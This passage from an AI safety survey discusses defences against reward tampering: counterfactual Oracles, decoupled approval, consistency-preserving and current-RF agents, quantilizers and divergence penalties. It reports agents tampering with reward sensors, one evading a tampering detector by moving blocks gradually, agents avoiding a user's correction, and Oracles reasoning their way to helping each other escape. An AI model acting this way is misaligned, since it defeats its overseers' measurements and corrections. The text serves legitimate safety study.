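An Oracle rewarded for accuracy on answers that people read would instead predict 10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. It would be exactly right, but only because its forecast had raised the profit. The counterfactual Oracle still has some error because it doesn't choose its answers for their effects. This error is small for questions like tomorrow's weather, which forecasts don't influence, and larger for share prices.

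### The cost of learning only from hidden answers

If erasures happen 1% of the time, the Oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples, because only erased answers provide feedback. Raising the erasure rate to 10% reduces the number of questions to about 10,000, but people then can't read one answer in ten. At any erasure rate, each training example requires an answer that nobody may read. The feedback is also slow, since an answer about prices in three months can't be scored until then.

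The software should skip learning when people read an answer. If it recorded the reward of 0 as feedback, the answer would count as perfect, because 0 is the highest possible score under the squared-error rule.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as a system that keeps learning while in use, from randomly chosen episodes. It adds that Paul Christiano proposed the same scheme under the name "counterfactual oversight", for systems that imitate people and oversee a larger AI system.

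Past events are an easier source of training data than erasures, because an answer can't change what has already happened. But Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that historical data contain no cases where a prediction affected its outcome. An Oracle trained on them could learn to predict either what will happen given its answer or what would happen without it, and both would fit the data equally well. Erasures help to settle this because they train the Oracle on questions whose answers people would normally have read. A designer could therefore do most of the training on historical data and use a smaller number of erasures afterwards.

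### Objections to the counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the Oracle can't manipulate the program that scores erased answers. This is a strong assumption because the program receives the Oracle's output in the episodes that determine its reward, and nobody can check that output for an attack without undoing the erasure. If the answer is a number, a very simple program can reject anything but digits, record the true value of F before reading the answer, and subtract one from the other. Scoring an essay requires something like a language-model judge, and Zhao and colleagues fooled several of those with a single colon. The output space therefore has to be small enough for the program to score safely.

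People may also spoil the design by repeating a question after an erasure, because they still want the answer. If someone asks another Oracle and reads the reply, F will reflect the effects of that reply, and the first Oracle will take this into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating a question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes think that people probably would repeat questions, perhaps in different words. Related questions cause the same problem, such as when someone who loses a forecast of a company's profit asks about its share price instead.

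In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the design, one reader suggests making the Oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. The reply is that if a user asks n times and each answer has a probability p of erasure, all the answers are erased with probability p^n, which is one in a million when p is 1% and n is three. Repeated erasures would also frustrate the user, and the Oracle would base its answers on what she did in response. The fix proposed in the reply is to make erasures rarer, so that she seldom needs to ask again, but this leaves the Oracle with even less feedback.

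Using several Oracles can undo the protection even when everyone follows the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask a counterfactual Oracle about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for people reading the other's. The same problem can arise in the company simulation if investors react to whichever forecast they see. For the company with a baseline of 6, an Oracle that assumes the other will predict 6 will itself predict 7.8. If the other Oracle takes this into account, it will predict 8.88. As this adjustment repeats, the predictions converge on 10.5, the same self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was meant to prevent.

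Using one random draw for both Oracles would solve this, because both answers would disappear together and each Oracle would predict 6. But competing companies would have to know about each other's Oracles and agree to share the draw. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding the problem requires an Oracle that predicts a world where Oracles can't exist, which nobody yet knows how to train. Such an Oracle would also be less useful for questions about a world full of AI systems.

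Another comment on *Oracle paper* describes a way for Oracles to coordinate without communicating. An Oracle might reason that similar Oracles think as it does, so if it gives an answer that helps Oracles escape, others have probably done so too, and one of them may be about to free it. An Oracle that considers only what its answer causes would not reason this way, since its answer can't change what other Oracles did earlier, but the designer would have to make sure that training produces such an Oracle.

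Finally, a long answer can do harm even if the Oracle gains nothing from the harm, because the reward gives it no reason to avoid dangerous messages. An untrained Oracle is unlikely to produce one by accident, since the chance of writing any particular 100-character message at random is one in 2^800. A greater worry is that the correct answer to a question may be dangerous. If somebody asks for the text of next year's most effective piece of propaganda, an accurate Oracle will supply it. The designer can vet the questions or restrict the answers to a permitted list, but then loses some of the freedom the counterfactual design was meant to provide.

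### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Erasure works for an Oracle because people can ignore an answer, but it does not work for a robot, whose actions change the world whether or not anyone looks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to separate the agent's feedback from its actions. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks a supervisor about the other, k. The supervisor replies with an approval δ(s, k), which reflects how good k would be, including all its later consequences. The agent learns from this feedback and receives none about a.

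Suppose an agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. The agent currently chooses each half the time. If it gets feedback on the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, and learns to press. With decoupled approval, it presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so the button adds an average of 5 to the feedback for both actions. Working then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, the same difference of 1 as if the button didn't affect feedback.

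Uesato and colleagues prove this for any *additive, query-independent corruption*, which means that tampering adds the same amount c to the feedback on every possible query. Their main algorithm is a policy gradient method. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction that makes k more likely, in proportion to the feedback. The average adjustment is

average of (δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s) = average of δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s) + (average of c) · (average of ∇log π(k | s)).

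The last term splits into two averages because c depends on the action taken, not on k. The average of ∇log π(k | s) is always zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. The average adjustment is therefore the same as with honest feedback, but the individual adjustments are noisier, since the agent in the example sees 1 or 11 for the same query.

This guarantee covers the average direction of learning, but not whether a neural network will reach the best policy. For a version based on Q-learning, Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between the learned values of actions converge to the differences in approval. That proof covers agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and it requires correcting for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the algorithm can converge on tampering.

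The assumption about corruption is strong. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which can raise the feedback on queries about themselves. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the agent asks about pressing it. If the agent presses with probability q, then asking about pressing yields 10q on average, while asking about working yields 1. Training favours pressing only if q is above 10%. An agent that chooses at random between the two actions presses 50% of the time and will learn to tamper. If it instead chooses at random among twenty actions, where the other nineteen each have an approval of 1, it presses only 5% of the time and will learn not to. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. A larger output space would then help, as long as the added actions are harmless and don't also raise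 the feedback on pressing.

The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent has to unlock. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

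| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

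The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably close to how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The policy gradient agent with decoupled approval disturbed them no more often. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The approval agents optimise one step at a time, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, and those without decoupling tampered only when they came across a block on the way to the apples. This one-step optimisation resembles the training in MONA.

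The tampering detector is a useful comparison because it penalised tampering directly. It caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. When the researchers then trained a new agent against it, that agent learned to move each block a little at a time, alternating between the two, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are encouraging, especially since Uesato and colleagues don't think that REALab satisfies their assumption about corruption. However, they trained most of the agents only twice. The approval also came from a neural network that had learned from the true reward, and training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge. A human supervisor would also have the harder job of imagining the results of actions that the agent never took.

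Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to use high-level actions, such as instructions to another program, which are easier for people to judge. One such instruction could start a long sequence of tampering. One-step optimisation does not protect against that, so decoupling would matter more.

### Actions that keep the evidence honest

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the agent's actions without asking the designer to list the dangerous ones. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which says how good each state of the world really is. It starts with a prior C(u), its initial probability for each possible utility function. The prior implies a probability C(r | s) that state s deserves a reward of r. The agent also makes a separate prediction B(r | s), the probability that it will observe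 a reward of r in that state. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The two sides agree when the reward sensor works. But if the agent has set the sensor to always report 1, it is certain to observe 1, whatever the state's true reward is.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess-playing agent is unsure what its designer wants. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. An unrestricted agent would lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second utility function, so the agent expects to conclude that losing was good, and it values the plan at 1. The restriction rules this plan out because the agent would be certain to observe a reward of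 1, while its prior gives only a 1/3 chance that a loss is worth 1. Losing with a working sensor has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the restricted agent prefers the neutral position.

The whole distribution has to match, not just the average. If the two utility functions were equally likely, the average value of a loss would be 0. A sensor stuck at 0 would match that average, but the restriction would still forbid it, because under the prior, a loss is worth either −1 or +1.

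Everitt and Hutter prove that for a consistency-preserving action a, the agent's value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

summed over states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by distorting it. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. In the same way, deciding to open a fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it contains milk, but looking inside should.

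This removes the incentive to distort the reward signal on its way to the agent. It does not cover agents that rewrite their own goals or beliefs, a case that Everitt and Hutter treat in a companion paper. The proof also covers only one action followed by one reward. It assumes that B and C agree wherever the sensor works, that at least one action passes the test, and that the agent won't break its sensor by accident. In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a fake reward of 3. The restricted agent chose among the permitted states, and under most settings the sensor worked in all of those states.

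The exact match may be too strict for a real agent. Almost any action has a tiny chance of leading to a broken sensor, so few if any actions would pass. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an approximate match would be enough. If a designer allowed an approximate match, a larger output space would give the agent more chances to find a tampering action that passes because of an error in the agent's estimates.

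### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues address agents that can rewrite the program that calculates their reward. Their solution, *current-RF optimisation*, goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. If R_t is the reward function in force at time t, an ordinary agent planning at time k tries to maximise the sum of R_t(s_t) over future states, so it can gain by changing R_t. A current-RF agent maximises the sum of R_k(s_t), so it scores every predicted state with its current reward function.

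Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.9 for each day that the office is clean and 0 for each day that it is dirty. It can clean for ten days, or rewrite its reward function to always return 1 and then do nothing. An ordinary agent predicts a reward of 9 from cleaning and 10 from rewriting. A current-RF agent scores both plans with its current reward function, so it predicts 9 from cleaning and 0 from leaving the office dirty, and it cleans.

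This can create a new problem, because an agent that optimises its current reward function may try to prevent the function from being corrected. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks. The user corrects the function when the agent walks past, and two other squares let the agent change the reward values of rocks and diamonds.

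An ordinary optimal agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. A current-RF agent that foresees how a new function would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. For accepting corrections, Everitt and colleagues prefer an agent that plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions, which may be false. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to use the other squares, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like this, which fits Langlois and Everitt's finding that Q-learning ignored human overrides.

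Another of their designs extends the idea behind the counterfactual Oracle. The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent can then prepare for corrections but gains nothing by influencing them. It may still want to find out what that function would have been, perhaps by interrogating the user forcefully. It could also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

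Current-RF optimisation removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function but not the incentive to tamper with its input. If the cleaning robot's function counts the messes in a camera image, the robot can still get the maximum reward by covering the camera. The result also assumes that the function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or systems can inspect the function, the agent may change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

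To remove the incentive for input tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world, as in the model-based utility functions proposed in response to the delusion box. The agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, or its beliefs won't track its progress. The reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly. A predictive model might represent 90% confidence that the office is clean as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. A reward function written for the old order would reward the robot for believing that the office is dirty.

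## Searching a large output space less hard

A tampering output is dangerous mainly when a system searches for the highest score it can get. A designer can therefore leave every output available, including those that tamper with the reward, and make the system stop short of the maximum score. The system will then also miss some of the best outputs that don't involve tampering.

### Quantilizers

The best-known proposal of this kind is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the problem with an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted way of choosing outputs, such as imitating a human trader. It ranks the outputs by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities that the base distribution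 gives them. If q is 1, it imitates the trader, and as q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximiser.

A system can approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/100 by drawing 1,000 outputs from the base distribution, keeping the ten with the highest scores and choosing one of those at random. Suppose one output in 10,000 tampers with the reward. The 1,000 draws then contain 0.1 tampering outputs on average. Even if these always reach the top ten, the chance of choosing one is 0.1/10, or 1%. With 100,000 draws, about ten outputs tamper, but the top 1% now contains 1,000 outputs, so the chance is still 1%.

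In general, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of any output by at most 1/q. If an event has probability p under the base distribution, then

probability under the quantilizer ≤ p/q.

The same reasoning limits harm. If the human trader costs other people £10 per trade on average, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 costs them at most £1,000 per trade on average. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what form the harm takes. Among all systems that stay within the 1/q limit for every output, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the limit allows.

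The number of possible outputs affects the bound only if it changes how often the trusted source would tamper. Adding a million outputs that the trader would never use does not change the bound. But if the base distribution chooses uniformly among all available commands, and many of the new commands tamper, p rises.

The earlier example with normally distributed errors, in which one output in 10,000 tampers, shows the trade-off.

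| q | Chance of tampering | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.1% | 1.24 |
| 1/100 | 1% | 1.87 |
| 1/1,000 | 10% | 2.16 |
| 1/10,000 | 100% | 0 |

The highest-scoring of 100,000 outputs, by comparison, has an average true value of almost zero. The table also shows why the designer should err on the side of a large q. Choosing 1/100 when 1/1,000 would have been better lowers the true value by 0.29, but choosing 1/10,000 loses all of it.

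Best-of-n sampling obeys the same bound with q = 1/n, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. Best-of-100 therefore tampers at most 1% of the time, and its average true value in the example is 1.76. Unlike best-of-n, a quantilizer with a fixed q can examine 100,000 outputs without raising its bound on tampering.

A quantilizer searches about as hard as a low-bandwidth Oracle. Selecting from the top 1% takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, the same as choosing from a list of 100 answers. But people have to vet the Oracle's list, while a quantilizer can produce outputs of any length that nobody has checked, and relies on the base distribution to make dangerous ones rare.

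Building a quantilizer is easy in some cases. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a generative model that imitates people, restricted to outputs that score above a threshold. If the system does this by discarding outputs below the threshold, it needs about 1/q draws for each one it keeps. A hundred draws of a short text take little compute, but a million draws of a month-long project take a lot. A comment on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

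### Quantilising over corrupt states

In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can do well if any reward might be false (the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards). They also show that random choice helps if false rewards are rare. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes to it and stays there.

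Let N be the number of states and k the largest number that can be corrupt. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain in it. It also assumes that high rewards are common, so that for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. With the best threshold, δ = 1 − √(k/N),

long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are corrupt. Then √(k/N) is 0.1 and the reward threshold is 0.9. At least 1,000 states should meet this threshold, and in the worst case, 100 of them are corrupt and have a true reward of 0. The agent then has a 90% chance of picking an uncorrupted state, whose true reward is at least 0.9, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.81 and its regret is at most 0.19.

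The bound depends only on the share of states that are corrupt, so doubling both the number of corrupt states and the total number of states leaves it unchanged. It falls slowly as corruption becomes rarer. When k of N states are corrupt and that share is small, the bound is roughly 2√(k/N), so halving it requires cutting the share to about a quarter of its value. If two of a hundred states are corrupt, the bound is 0.26, whereas the two Bayesian agents described earlier could have a regret of 0.99 under the same assumptions.

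Choosing at random helps because corrupt states, where the reward is false, are often exactly the ones a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that random choice would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

It also matters whether an agent chooses at random among actions or among the states they lead to, since extra actions can make only the first choice less safe. In one of their examples, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With twenty actions, an agent that picks actions at random ends up in the corrupt state 95% of the time. Common learning methods that add some randomness to their actions fail here for the same reason. An agent that picks at random between the two states reaches the honest state half the time, however many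 actions lead to each.

The researchers tested the method on a small grid with 25 states. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
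|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Quantilising did better in every case, but its results varied widely between runs, since an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. None of the grids satisfies the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common, because at least 20 of the 25 tiles are empty. With a single goal tile, the theorem's recommended threshold of 0.8 gave hardly any true reward.

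Few real agents can earn a reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues prove a second bound for agents that have to keep moving. The agent chooses at random among high-scoring policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, because otherwise the policies might all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. This bound is often much weaker than the first, and the method takes too much data, memory and computation to use in practice.

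They also speculate that policies that deliberately tamper could be rare among high-scoring policies, because overriding a sensor may take a long and specific sequence of actions. That is plausible for an agent with simple motor controls, but less so for one that can overwrite its score with a single command.

### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers of language models often use a softer restraint. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the new policy P and a base policy P₀, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The training then maximises

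λ · (average observed reward) − KL(P‖P₀).

Marklund and colleagues call λ the optimisation pressure. The best policy under this rule multiplies the base probability of each option by an amount proportional to e^(λr), where r is the option's expected observed reward. At λ = 0 the result is the base policy, and it approaches a maximiser as λ grows.

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, but the effect of a divergence penalty depends on their size. In the example with normal errors, the best λ is about 0.8, which gives an average true value of 0.69, and the system tampers 14% of the time. If tampering scored 1,000 instead of 10, the quantilizer's results would not change, but the best average true value possible with the penalty would fall to about 0.006, because even slight pressure towards high scores would strongly favour tampering.

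A fixed limit on KL divergence also allows more tampering than it seems to. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and tampers at most 1% of the time in the example. Another policy with the same divergence could tamper 57% of the time. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make one rare output thousands of times more likely if it leaves the rest of its behaviour mostly unchanged.

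### Why a little optimisation can help

Marklund and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a reward that is safe for a very capable maximiser may need an enormous number of bits. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent penalised for diverging from P₀, which chooses uniformly among the policies that achieve V₀, the best average true reward possible without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is some chance that a few of these policies turn out to be better than others.

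By the theorem, for any number of bits B > 0, there is a reward r̂ containing at most B bits about the true reward, and a pressure λ > 0, for which the restrained agent still averages more than V₀. So a reward that would be catastrophic for a maximiser can be useful to an agent that follows it only slightly.

The proof builds r̂ by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise:

r̂ = η · r\* + noise.

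The designer can make the information in r̂ arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough η. When λ is close to zero, the noise favours good and bad policies equally often, so it cancels on average, while the small contribution from true reward consistently favours better policies. The true reward therefore rises at first as λ increases, at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the base policies.

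For example, suppose there are two base policies, and in any environment one is worth 0.4 and the other 0.6. Then V₀ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.01. If η and λ are both 0.1, the agent gains about 0.0001.

The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it may be too small to be useful. Designers also can't apply the theorem directly, because it builds r̂ from the true reward, which they can't write down, and it doesn't establish how high λ can go before performance starts to fall. The errors in r̂ are random and independent of the true reward, so the proof doesn't cover a reward that consistently overrates tampering.

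Marklund and colleagues mention stopping training early as another practical form of restraint. They acknowledge that any such limit reduces what the system can achieve.

### When the base distribution also tampers

The bound p/q is useful only if p is much smaller than q. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, opened Roth and colleagues' planted folder in about a third of runs when it had no warning. If this model supplied the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 could open the folder in every run without breaking the bound. A divergence penalty has the same weakness, because the penalty is small when behaviour that is already common becomes more common.

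Basing a quantilizer on careful human programmers might be safer, but it would also limit originality. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play its famous move 37 about once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer based on human play, with q = 1/100, would play it at most 1% of the time, and the same limit would apply to an equally rare act of tampering.

Ordinary behaviour can also carry large risks that its benefits normally balance. A quantilizer may multiply the expected harm by up to 1/q, with no guarantee that it will multiply the benefits too. If every high-scoring action is harmful, choosing among them at random still causes harm.

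### Long sequences

A limit that looks strict for one step may be weak for a whole task. Suppose a base policy tampers on one step in 10,000, and a quantilizer raises this to one in 100. Over 100 steps, the base policy has about a 1% chance of tampering at least once, while the quantilizer's chance can reach 63%.

The danger is greater when harm depends on a combination of steps. For example, a system might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base distribution that gives each action a probability of 1/2. A quantilizer with q = 1/2, applied separately each minute, can choose the better-scoring action every time. Over a million minutes, it could use its trades to send any million-bit program to a computer that records them. The full sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, even though each choice is only twice as likely.

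Quantilizing the entire sequence at once avoids this. Suppose a system outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 1/8, a quantilizer applied to each number separately picks both from above 0.875. It scores 1.875 on average, but it makes any pair in that range 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer applied to the pair as a whole picks randomly from pairs that sum to at least 1.5. It scores 1.67 on average, but it makes no pair more than eight times as likely.

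For a long task, however, the system would have to sample whole plans from the base distribution and evaluate them. A system that quantilises over short stretches is easier to build, but it loses the guarantee for the task as a whole.

### Base models that have to guess

In practice, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people do, rather than the people themselves. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a penalty for diverging from such a model can be unreliable, even if the people are entirely trustworthy.

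The difficulty arises when the predictor is Bayesian, meaning it keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the person. One hypothesis might be that she always works honestly. Another might be that she works honestly until something unprecedented happens, then does whatever raises the reward. Both predict the same behaviour until that event, so past data cannot favour the first over the second. The second stays in the mixture, with a lower weight because it is more complicated.

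Suppose the second hypothesis has a weight w of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The mixture then gives every sequence at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. An agent that follows the hypothesis exactly therefore has a total KL divergence from the mixture of at most log(1/w), or 13.9 nats, however many steps it takes. Over a million steps, the average penalty per step is negligible. The agent may also be able to cause the unprecedented event itself, and a large output space gives it many ways to do something that nobody has done before.

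Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but when they trained a language model with reinforcement learning, they found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. Real neural networks are also not exact Bayesian predictors. As an alternative, they propose a theoretical base model that is more cautious about what the person might not do.

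A quantilizer would be harder to exploit in this way. If it treats the whole task as one output and uses q = 1/100, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million sequence to at most one in 10,000. But the designer has to know that the predictor gives dangerous sequences such a low probability, and there is little evidence for checking this in a new situation.

### Restricting where the agent ends up

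Another response is to compare the states that policies visit instead of the actions they choose. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 steps. On the first step, the base policy has a one in 1,000 chance of entering the room with the reward sensor, and a robot that enters stays there. A policy that always enters differs from the base policy only in that first choice. Its action penalty is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which averages 0.007 nats per step, but the share of time spent with the sensor rises from 0.1% to 100%. A penalty on the states it visits would be about 6.9 nats per step, a thousand times as large relative to the reward it can collect there.

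Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for penalties of this kind. They assume that observed and true reward have a correlation of c across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They measure how far a new policy's visits depart from these by the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ(x)²/μ₀(x) − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the new and base policies spend in each combination x of state and action. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

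gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · (gain in observed reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²)).

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a gain of 1 in observed reward guarantees a gain of at least 0.5 in true reward. If χ² is 4, true reward could fall by up to 0.25. In the sensor room, χ² is 999, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

The squaring makes this measure much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare situations becoming common. It still requires a base policy under which the observed reward is a decent guide, and a state description that includes whatever tampering changes. It has no special advantage when a language model writes one answer and a judge scores it, because if the whole answer counts as a single action, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting visited states.

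### Tests of restraint

The best-of-n experiments described earlier directly test searching less hard, because best-of-n can make any output at most n times more likely. Where Khalaf, Yu and their colleagues saw true reward peak and then fall as n grew, a smaller n would have given better answers. These results support searching moderately less hard to reduce gaming, but they don't test whether doing so reduces tampering. The researchers also needed a measure of true reward to find the best n, which a designer may have for mathematics problems but not for open-ended work.

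Another approach is to restrain the system only where its reward looks unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several learned estimates of an action's value disagree, or when annotators disagree about the reward itself. This method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds. Neither those tests nor others with simulated robots involved language models, and the annotators were simulated.

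Singha assumes that larger errors in the reward come with greater uncertainty, which seems reasonable for unfamiliar actions and ambiguous tasks. Successful tampering, however, may produce large errors with little uncertainty. A sensor stuck at its maximum gives the same reading every time, so after enough experience the system's reward estimates will agree and give little sign that the reward is wrong.
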